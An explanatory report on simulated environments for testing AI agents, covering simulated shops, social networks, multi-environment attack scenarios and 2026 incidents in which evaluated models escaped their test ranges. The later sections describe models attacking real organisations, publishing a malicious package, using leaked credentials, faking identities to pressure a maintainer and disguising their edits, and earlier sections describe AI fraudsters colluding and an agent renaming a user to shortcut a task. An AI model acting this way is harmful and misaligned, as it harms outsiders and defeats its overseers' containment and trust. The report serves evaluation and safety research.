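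### A vending machine that a formula keeps in business

Running a business takes longer than making one payment, and it tests whether an agent can stick to a plan. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents a simulated vending machine and $500, and charges them $2 a day. Backlund and Petersson, who work at the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, chose a business partly because the ability to acquire capital and manage resources would matter in many scenarios where an AI system becomes dangerous.

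The agent finds wholesalers through a web search and emails them. GPT-4o writes the replies, using real information about each supplier. Deliveries arrive some days later. A second AI agent plays the person who stocks the vending machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which takes 5 to 10 real hours and about 25 million tokens.

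The simulator uses a formula to model customers' purchases. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall when the price rises. Suppose a drink sells 10 units a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of −1.5, and the agent buys it for $1.00. Raising the price by 10%, to $2.20, cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 units, and increases daily profit from $10.00 to $10.20. Raising it by 20%, to $2.40, cuts sales to 7 units and profit to $9.80. The agent can find the best price by trial and error. The simulator also adjusts sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products, and adds some random variation.

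The score is the agent's final net worth, counting its cash, any cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price. The table shows some of the averages over five runs per model, and the result of one person who played for five hours with no preparation.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
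| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Four of the nine models ended with an average net worth below their starting $500. An agent that did nothing for 50 days would still have $400, so a net worth a little under $500 shows almost no skill. The best model sold nothing in its worst run. It acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up.

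### A real shop run by Claude

Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. Willison quotes part of its prompt in *Project Vend*, an instruction to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Al-Sibai reports in Futurism that the experiment lasted about a month.

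According to Anthropic, the shop lost money, employees talked the model into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and the model at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of nine | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees |
| Evidence | Five runs | One run of about a month |
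| Money | Rose from $500 to $2,218 on average | Fell |
| How it lost its grip | Closed a business that was still open | Claimed to be human |

In the table, the later model did worse in the real shop than its predecessor did in the simulated one, but this is not a good test of the simulation because the two shops differ in nearly every respect, including the customers, the products and how the experimenters judged success. The real shop's customers were staff at an AI company who enjoyed tricking a chatbot, which made them harsher than most shops' customers. A single real run might also have been unlucky, as many Vending-Bench runs were.

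In both cases the model came to believe something false about its own situation and acted on it. But the discounts could not have happened in Vending-Bench, because a formula simulates the customers and they cannot ask for one. A model could have become excellent at running the simulated business without facing the problem that cost the real shop money.

Anthropic and Andon Labs later ran a second phase with newer models and put another AI agent, a CEO named Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though it calls the results mixed. Because the models and the organisation changed together, it is unclear which change helped.

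More simulated shops have appeared since then. *AutoVend* (2026) lists three from 2026, which are a supermarket, a cross-border online shop and a group of up to four online stores with a shared warehouse. It also mentions two extensions by Andon Labs, Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year, and an arena in which several agents run competing machines. Results from these tests have started to include more than final wealth, because a bank balance doesn't explain why an agent succeeded. Business Arena, the cross-border shop, traces gains and losses to particular actions. Competition between agents also lets a test show dishonesty towards rivals, which a single machine and a formula can't.

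### Simulated social networks

In 2020, before language models were good enough to simulate users, Facebook researchers described WW, a scaled-down version of the platform in which bots acted as users, some of them as scammers looking for victims. The bots ran on Facebook's real software but were kept apart from its real users. Engineers could change one of the platform's rules and see whether it became harder for the scammers to reach anyone.

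Those bots clicked and searched but communicated little with each other. Language models can read a post and write a reply. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses them to simulate up to a million users on a platform modelled on X or Reddit. Like the mock bank, the simulator has a database and a set of tools for changing it. The database holds users, posts, comments and follow relationships. The simulator also has a feed algorithm and a clock.

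Each simulated user has a profile, taken from a real account or written by a language model, and a memory of what it has seen and done. The feed algorithm chooses which posts it sees. The X version mixes popular posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers that match the user's interests, and it favours newer posts and authors with many followers. The Reddit version gives each post a "hot score",

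*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t₀*) ÷ 45,000,

where *u* and *d* are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds and *t₀* is a fixed date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 100 more upvotes than downvotes ranks level with one that has 10 more and is 12.5 hours newer.

Time advances in steps of three minutes. Each user has a probability of being active for each hour of the day. An active user reads its feed and chooses one or more of 21 actions, such as posting, liking, following, muting or doing nothing. These actions update the database before the next step.

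The largest experiment, with a million ordinary users and 196 core users, compared the spread of true and false news over 60 steps. Core users had a 10% chance of being active and ordinary users a 1% chance. If that chance applies to each step, ordinary users were active 0.6 times on average, and about 55% of them (0.99⁶⁰) never did anything. This may be fairly realistic, since many people on real networks rarely post, but the experiment was much smaller than a million conversations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off between more users, longer runs and more careful behaviour from each user when computing power is fixed.

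Yang and colleagues tested the simulator against 198 real cases of a post spreading on Twitter. They gave the simulated users the profiles and connections of the people involved, then measured how many users passed the post on and how far it travelled. The simulated curves differed from the real ones by about 30%. Posts reached roughly the right number of people, but the chains of reposts were too short.

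They also repeated a known experiment on herd behaviour, in which researchers gave new comments an artificial first vote. When that vote was a like, simulated and human users reacted in much the same way. When it was a dislike, human users tended to correct it, while simulated users piled on. This is a serious error for a study of coordinated influence, because such a campaign might try to start a pile-on.

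### Ten fraudsters and a hundred users

OASIS by itself has no way for a group of users to conspire. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) added shared channels, a group memory and feedback among the malicious agents to study coordinated campaigns. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to financial fraud and is the most detailed study of its kind.

Ren and colleagues' main experiment has 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters start with posts that cover 28 types of fraud, including fake investments, jobs, prizes and charities. Ren and colleagues added private chats to OASIS so that the simulation could follow each fraud from a public post, through private messages that build trust, to a request for money. All the fraudsters are told to get as many users as possible to transfer money, but they decide for themselves whether and how to cooperate.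 They can use only the platform's ordinary functions, and they are no more active than other users.

The study reports two rates:

conversation rate = private chats that end in a successful fraud ÷ all private chats between fraudsters and users

population rate = users defrauded by the end ÷ all ordinary users

| Model playing the fraudsters | Conversation rate | Population rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
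| Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 76.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 4% |

As in a network intrusion, skill at one stage of the fraud wasn't enough. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most persuasive in private, but DeepSeek-R1 defrauded more than twice as many people. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more public comments than the other models, which kept its posts in people's feeds, and its agents supported each other's posts and approached the same victims.

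To isolate the effect of cooperation, Ren and colleagues removed the fraudsters' private channel and kept everything else the same. In the study's most important result, DeepSeek-R1's population rate fell from 41% to 17% and its conversation rate from 60% to 35%. A drop of 24 users in 100 is too large to dismiss easily, but the users influence each other, so a hundred users in one simulated world are weaker evidence than a hundred separate trials.

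Smaller differences are less convincing because the study gives DeepSeek-V3's population rate as 11%, 12% and 15% in different places for what appears to be the same set-up. Warning labels on fraudulent posts cut the rate from 15% to 10%, which is hardly more than that spread. An AI monitor that banned suspicious accounts cut it from 15% to 3% without banning any ordinary users, and having all ordinary users warn each other cut it to 2%.

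Ren and colleagues found that the share of users defrauded fell when there were more ordinary users for each fraudster, from 12% of 100 users to 7.5% of 200 and 1.4% of 500. But doubling the population from 100 to 200 gave the ten fraudsters more people to choose from, and the number of victims rose from 12 to 15. It fell to 7 only when there were 500 users.

The choice of model to play the victims had the largest effect. In the main experiments, Qwen-2.5-32B played the ordinary users. When Ren and colleagues replaced it with a larger Qwen model, DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 11% to 4%, and when DeepSeek-V3 played both sides, it fell to 1%. That is an elevenfold difference, whereas the fraudsters' cooperation changed the result by a factor of about 2.4. The 41% reflects how easily one model can be deceived by another and isn't an estimate of how many people would lose money.

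Some findings don't depend on who the victims are, because an evaluator can see them in the logs. Apart from Llama 3.1 405B, which often chose to do nothing, the models hardly ever refused to take part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of the rest, refused in only 0.3% of cases. The agents also chose to divide up the work and back each other's stories.

### How much do simulated people behave like people?

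The doubt about Qwen's credulity applies to the whole field. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how 35 studies that simulate societies with language models, including OASIS, tried to show that their simulated people behaved like real ones. Twelve studies relied mainly on a judgement that the behaviour looked human, sometimes made by the author or another language model. Fourteen relied mainly on reproducing a familiar social pattern, such as people following the crowd, and only 12 on a comparison with human data (some studies had more than one main method). In the reviewers' view, even the most rigorous studies failed to show that their simulations were accurate enough for their purpose.

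Social scientists had this problem long before language models. Older simulations gave each person a few simple rules, and critics complained that a modeller with enough rules to adjust could reproduce almost any pattern. Language models make the simulated people more lifelike but their behaviour harder to explain. Nobody can say why a model gave a particular answer, the same input can produce different answers, and models asked to play a member of a group tend to produce a stereotype.

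*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the review, adds a subtler problem. Language models are trained on the scientific literature, so simulated users who follow the crowd may be repeating a published finding about crowds instead of producing it independently. The same could be true of fraud, since the training data presumably includes many warnings about scams. Reproducing a known pattern would then be weak evidence that the simulation can predict an unknown one.

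One defence is that no simulation is fully realistic and none needs to be, provided it is accurate enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg accept this standard but say that the studies seldom meet it. By this standard, Ren and colleagues' simulation may be good enough to compare cooperating fraudsters with solitary ones but not to predict losses. Even the comparison assumes that real people would be swayed by the same things as Qwen. The study tested the effect of cooperation only on victims played by one model, and repeating the test with several models would have been an easy check.

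A second answer is to keep the tool and improve the method. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, raises the worry that researchers will read too much into noise, but argues that predicting behaviour would be valuable enough to justify looking for a rigorous method. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) ask the newcomers questions on behalf of researchers who already used social simulation, and discuss how their own field could use language models productively. Larooij and Törnberg themselves still call the approach promising.

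The position paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) states its demand in its title. A robustness audit changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the underlying model, and checks whether the conclusion survives. Ren and colleagues did a small audit of this kind when they swapped the victims, and the absolute fraud rate did not hold up. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) go further and question the old hope, revived by AI, that society follows universal laws which the right computer model could reveal. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) leaves open whether language models are suitable for social simulation at all.

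The objection is weaker where the real population will also consist of AI agents. In a market like Bansal and colleagues', the customers' agents would be language models in real life too, so their bias toward the first offer in the simulation is a finding about the kind of agent people would use. An evaluator would still have to guess which models people will use and what instructions they will give them, and the simulation leaves out the human customers who decide whether to trust such an agent again.

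## How can one scenario run across several of these worlds?

A real attack on a water company could affect its office network, its customers' bills and public opinion within a day. Most of the environments described so far reproduce only one of these, so an agent that takes over a simulated company can't set off a rumour on a simulated social network. To join them, designers have to make actions in one environment affect another.

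Power engineers already run one scenario across several simulators, because an electricity grid and the data network that controls it affect each other. In this method, called co-simulation, the simulators run as separate programs while a framework passes data between them and keeps events in the right order. Aziz, Og and colleagues (2026) joined five programs this way in *Efficient Co-simulator Integration with Application to Smart Grids*. Four simulate the power flow, the data network, a voltage controller and a system that estimates the state of the grid. The fifth only collects and stores the others' output, as a shared event log would in a test of an AI agent.

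### What the environments have to share

The environments need a common clock. The simplest method, lock-step, moves every simulator forward by the same small interval, even though most have nothing new to do at most steps. Aziz and colleagues also tried letting each simulator run until the next event that matters to another. In one of their scenarios, this was just as accurate and more than four times as fast.

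Keeping simulated time is more complicated with an AI agent because the model takes time to choose each action. In Vending-Bench, simulated time moves only when the agent acts. *ARE* (2025) describes a Meta platform whose clock keeps running while the agent works out its next step, so a slow agent can miss a deadline. If the agent chooses to wait, the platform jumps ahead to the next event, and a scenario that would take hours can finish in minutes.

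A company network made of virtual machines can't easily skip ahead in time, because its servers run real software in real time. A scenario that joins it to other simulated worlds would therefore probably have to run at the network's pace. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on The Last Ones took more than 15 hours, long enough to include a night's sleep for simulated customers.

People and accounts also have to match, so that the customer who receives a bill is the same person who complains about it online. Meta's team filled simulated phones with invented messages, contacts and calendars, and found it hard to keep the apps consistent. They generated the contents in a set order, starting from one invented person, but more complex links between apps remain unsolved. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), which tests whether agents fall for impostors,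 gives more than 30 simulated apps one shared contact list and one password manager.

The environments also need agreed interfaces that define what data each one sends and in what form. Military simulators have standard protocols for exchanging data about vehicles and gunfire. Knobbout and Foorthuis (2024), in *Simulating the Weaponization of Public Opinion in Multi-Domain Scenarios*, found no such standard for connecting these simulators to a simulated social network. For cyber ranges, Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *ACTING*, propose a common language for describing the machines, storyline, expected actions and scoring in one file.

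### A water bill that rises tenfold

Suppose Northside Water, the fictional company from the mock bank example, has 200 customers who each used 50 cubic metres of water at £1.70. Their bills should be £85. An evaluator joins a simulated company network, a mock billing system and a mock social network, and asks an agent to damage the company's reputation. The shared log might look like this:

| Event | Time | Environment | What happened | Caused by |
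|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Company network | The agent signs in as billing clerk C17 | – |
| 2 | 09:12 | Billing system | C17's account raises the price to £17.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 09:15 | Billing system | The scheduled billing run sends 200 bills of £850 | 2 |
| 4 | 09:16 | Social network | The simulated customers receive their bills | 3 |
| 5 | 09:21 | Social network | Customer 0412 posts a complaint | 4 |
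| 6 | 09:34 | Social network | Customer 0388 shares the complaint | 5 |
| 7 | 09:50 | Billing system | A simulated manager sees the posts and restores the old price | 5, 6 |

Each environment has to pass some facts on and hold others back.

| From | To | Passes on | Holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | Billing system | Which account has signed in, and its permissions | That an agent controls the account |
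| Billing system | Social network | Customer number, usual bill, new bill, time | Why the price rose |
| Social network | Billing system | Public posts about the company | Customers' private messages |

If the billing system sent the simulated customers a message that an intruder had changed the price, they would start discussing a hack that nobody had announced. The manager's reaction in the last row completes a loop by limiting the damage. Without that reaction, the price would stay at £17.00 however many people complained, and the agent would look more effective than it was.

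A scorer can tell from this log that the agent got as far as the social network. The agent caused overcharging of 200 × (£850 − £85) = £153,000, but nobody has paid, so customers have lost nothing yet. The first complaint came 9 minutes after the price change, and the company took 38 minutes to correct the price.

The last column lets a scorer trace a complaint back to the agent's action and ignore one about low water pressure. But the software records only that customer 0412 posted after receiving the bill, which doesn't show that the bill caused the complaint. The evaluator should also run the scenario without an agent and count how many customers complain on an ordinary morning.

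A scorer can also use more than the log. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), another test of agents facing impostors, scores the agents from tool logs, the environment's state and recorded conversations. An agent that promises to check a caller's identity gets no credit unless it uses a tool to do so.

One overall score is convenient, but its formula affects the result. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, give points for milestones within a task and calculate

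score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × *C*,

where *C* is 1 if the agent reaches every milestone and 0 otherwise. Suppose signing in to the billing system is worth 4 points, changing the bills 4 and causing a public complaint 2. An agent that changes the bills but provokes no complaint earns 8 of 10 points and scores 0.4, while one that also provokes a complaint scores 1. This is reasonable if only the finished attack matters, but 200 false bills would be a serious incident even if every customer kept quiet. Separate scores for each environment would show this.

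The Last Ones groups its 32 steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Evaluators could borrow this structure and give each environment its own set of milestones.

A language model reading the log is not enough to check order and timing. Meta's verifier compares each state-changing action with an expected one and checks that it came after the actions it depends on. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model that judged the whole run at once. The verifier assumes that only one set of actions solves the task, which suits an errand on a phone better than an attack, where several routes may work.

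### Faults that joining adds

If the social network's clock runs ten minutes slow, the first complaint appears in the log at 09:11, a minute before the agent changed the price. A scorer that checks the order of events would then not attribute the complaint to the price change. Smaller errors arise when environments exchange data only at fixed intervals, because an event between two exchanges isn't passed on until the next one. *Towards an Efficient Simulation Approach for Transmission Systems with ICT Infrastructures* (2023) avoids this problem in power-grid simulations by synchronising whenever an event occurs.

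A service may also fail to react. If the connection between the billing system and the social network breaks, no complaints appear, and the result looks the same as if the customers didn't mind the price change. To rule this out, the evaluator can change the price with a script before the test and see whether complaints appear. The log should also record sending and receiving separately, as events 3 and 4 do. Some tests deliberately make tools fail at random, because real services fail that way too, and the log then has to distinguish deliberate failures from accidental ones.

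A shortcut can let the agent skip an environment. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask in the company chat, so it renamed another user to match. Shared accounts make such shortcuts more powerful. If the company network and the social network use the same login database, the agent could post complaints from customers' accounts without changing any bills, and a scorer that counted complaints would give it full marks.

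That should count only if a real attacker could take the same shortcut. One could invent angry customers with fake accounts, so an agent that did this would have found a realistic route. But a real water company doesn't hold its customers' social media passwords, so taking over their accounts would exploit the test's design and show nothing about real companies.

Long runs also need checkpoints, which are saved states from which a run can restart after a fault. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent whose entire history is a numbered log that only one program writes to. An agent that stops can resume from this log, but the log restores only the conversation. If the billing system is restored to its state at 09:10, the log will still include a price change made after 09:10 that the billing system no longer has.

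The evaluator therefore has to save every environment at the same simulated moment, along with any undelivered messages between them. In a copy saved 30 seconds after event 3, the billing system would have sent its bills, but customers wouldn't have received them yet. After a restart from that copy, the bills would be lost unless the log held them for delivery.

### What people have built

TheAgentCompany is a simulated software firm with 175 tasks and four services, for code, documents, project planning and chat. Language models play the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a job and responsibilities, and an agent may have to ask one of them for information it needs elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' results, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30% of the tasks, but that 2025 result is little evidence of how current models would perform. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on the same services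 to test agents with a much larger set of tools. The services are separate programs, but they are all for office work, so the benchmark covers only one domain.

AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* page describes RepliBench as a benchmark for detecting replication abilities in AI systems. A model replicates when it copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. Outside a test, this would cross several domains, because the model would need its own files, a server and probably money to pay for it. A mock cloud provider and a mock bank could simulate the server and the payment, but they would be connected only if the provider refused to start the server until the bank had recorded the payment.

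Environments for training people combine more domains than those for testing AI agents. *A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a device in a home and ends with a power cut at a military base. The range also has mock energy-market services, so an intrusion can have economic as well as physical effects. Its developers have not yet tested how well it evaluates teams.

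Knobbout and Foorthuis's Dutch simulator is closest to the Northside Water example. Their software monitors a military simulation for events near simulated civilians, such as gunfire or a passing tank. Each civilian has an account on a mock social network, and a language model turns the event into a post. Other simulated users reply, and some spread false versions of the event.

The link is automatic in only one direction. If a post warns of hostile forces beside a road, the simulated convoy keeps going until a human playing the commander changes its route. In the Northside Water example, the equivalent would be event 7 happening only if somebody was on duty to restore the price.

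Christou and colleagues' platform connects cyber ranges at different organisations. It links each action to the trainee who took it and combines the measurements from all the ranges into one score. One scenario covers interference with satellite navigation and its effects on ships. The project hasn't yet published a quantitative evaluation.

The NATO exercise Locked Shields is broader still. According to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), 16 teams had two days to defend power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and a new election system against about 8,000 attacks. They also had to handle public communications and questions of international law.

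| Environment | Who is tested | Domains joined |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | AI agent | One: office work |
| AISI's Cooling Tower | AI agent | Two: office network and industrial control |
| Smart energy range | Human trainees | Three: office network, industrial control and energy market |
| Dutch military simulator | Human trainees | Two: battlefield and social network |
| Locked Shields 2026 | Human teams | At least four: industrial systems, communications, elections and public messaging |

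The two tests with impostors combine conversations and personal apps, including financial ones, but the AI agent is the target. An attacker poses as someone the agent's user trusts and tries to persuade the agent to take a harmful action. In the larger test, every base model was persuaded at least some of the time, and the agents made fewer than 32% of the possible checks.

A limited search found no published evaluation that takes one AI agent through cyber, financial and social stages in a single run, with or without an industrial stage. Such a test would be worth building because separate tests can't show whether an agent would think of using a billing system to change public opinion. As with Cooling Tower, the evaluator should start some runs partway through, here at event 2, so that agents weak at network intrusion still reach the later stages.

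### Stages that are hard to simulate

In the Northside Water log, the agent signs in as clerk C17. It may have tricked the clerk into revealing a password, but the log starts too late to show this. AISI's early ranges had the same gap because they granted initial access. Ghanem said his team also didn't test whether an agent could make use of a company's staff once inside. The ranges therefore left out deceiving people, which agents did in a later AISI test to pursue their goals, CPO Magazine reported.

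An evaluator has four main ways to deal with a stage like this.

| Option | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person plays the clerk | Responds like a human, and can be suspicious or careless | Slow, costly, hard to repeat, and aware of the test |
| A language model plays the clerk | Available at any hour for hundreds of runs | The result depends on which model plays the role |
| An expert judges the attempt | Can assess an attempt that would be unsafe to carry out | Gives an opinion without showing what a victim would do |
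| The evaluator grants the step | Cheap, and the same in every run | Shows nothing about the step itself |

A human role-player is the best choice when the stage depends on trust and the evaluator needs only a few runs, but someone would have to be available whenever the agent got in touch, which is hard to arrange during a 15-hour attack. A language model is always available, but some models are much easier to fool than others, as in Ren and colleagues' fraud simulation. The same model should therefore play the clerk for every agent in a comparison.

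Expert judgement works best on something finished, such as a deceptive email or a piece of malicious code. Ghanem said human grading was still the fastest way for his team to learn how well a model could write malware. Replacing the expert with a language model saves time but adds errors. AISI reported that two models disagreed with human annotators on whether agents had behaved safely roughly 23% and 28% of the time, and that the models were too lenient in most languages.

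Granting the step is the right default when the evaluator mainly wants to know what happens afterwards. The evaluator can then run a separate study with volunteers to estimate how often the missing step would succeed. Suppose an agent gets a password from 20% of the volunteers who play clerks, and completes the rest of the attack in 60% of the runs that start with a password. The whole attack would then succeed for an estimated 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of clerks approached. This estimate holds only if the volunteers' accounts have the same permissions as the account granted in the range. If the agent starts with a supervisor's account instead, 12% is probably too high.

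## Can agents be kept inside the simulated world?

Two boundaries keep an agent under test away from real systems. A sandbox, the isolated machine where its commands run, protects the evaluator's own computers, and a network boundary protects everyone else's. In the summer of 2026, AI companies and evaluators disclosed a series of tests in which agents had attacked real organisations and people. In most of these tests, the agent did not break out of the sandbox. It reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open, by mistake or on purpose.

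### Why evaluators left the internet on

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that human attackers have the internet and that the agents needed it to download tools. An agent without access can use only the programs the evaluator has installed, so it may fail because it lacks a tool that a real intruder could download in a minute. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most that a model could do. It says both choices were common practice among evaluators.

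The risk was small while agents were weak. GPT-4o, which completed fewer than two of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, was unlikely to break into a real company by accident. AISI judged the trade-off acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

Other evaluators meant to seal their ranges, which held no customer data and no working service that an agent could damage. Anthropic now thinks that treating such ranges as safe for that reason underestimated the agent, since a capable model running without safeguards is a threat even when its surroundings contain nothing sensitive. The safety of a fictional range therefore depends on the boundary around it.

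In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### A fictional company with a real address

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited flaws in shared infrastructure during a cyber evaluation, reached the internet, and broken into outside systems. The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

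The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model might have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Irregular had built all the environments, and each task was a capture-the-flag puzzle. The prompts described each environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

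In one puzzle, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company and attacked it in four runs. It took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models, also working in Irregular's environment, broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target.

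Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's database.

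In the remaining incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. All three models used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The chance that an agent with an open connection will attack somebody is presumably higher, because Anthropic counted every run that might have had internet access, and most probably didn't. The search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found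 no further case of similar severity.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction explaining that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". Preventing an escape requires stronger containment, whereas Anthropic and Irregular needed to check whether the test environment was closed off.

### What the models did when the targets looked real

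All the models saw signs that they were on the real internet, and they responded differently.

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real; in two, reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued until the session timed out |
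| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and decided it was a replica; later realised that its target was real | Stopped |

In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged by this because the most recent of the three models had behaved best. It also said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

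Anthropic changed its mind after experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately and asked whether the evidence came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the items as real, but during the incident the model had clearly described the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. The model could therefore recognise the real internet, but seldom did so during the task.

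The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. When a blunter message stated that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

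If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have reduced it. The replays fit better with a model that had settled on a plan and interpreted the evidence to suit it. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and describes the model as reckless. It acknowledges a weakness in the replays, which is that each starts partway through a transcript that already contains out-of-scope behaviour, and this may itself push the model to continue.

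The internal research model kept attacking in most replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in replays where Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might have prevented its four attacks, but they would be a weak defence against a model like Mythos 5.

### The institute's own incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

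In the evaluation, seven models attempted two cyber ranges over 122 runs. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, the agent created fake identities and used them to pressure a project's maintainer to accept the malicious code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI says it had never before seen a model aim social engineering at real people.

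iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how the agent picked its victims. It mistook two unconnected developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. At one point it wrote that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it still appears to have treated the developers as characters in the scenario.

The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. So the shares in the table aren't based on independent runs, and the gap between the two models is less certain than it looks. Besides endangering outsiders, open internet access makes the results less reliable, because an evaluator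 can restore a range to its starting state after each run but can't do the same for GitHub.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the GitHub attack. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Since all the models started from the same transcript, most of the difference must come from the models.

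AISI repeatedly edited the summary of earlier work given to the model to describe the target as a real person unconnected with the evaluation. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out. It wrongly described real targets as simulated but never made the opposite error.

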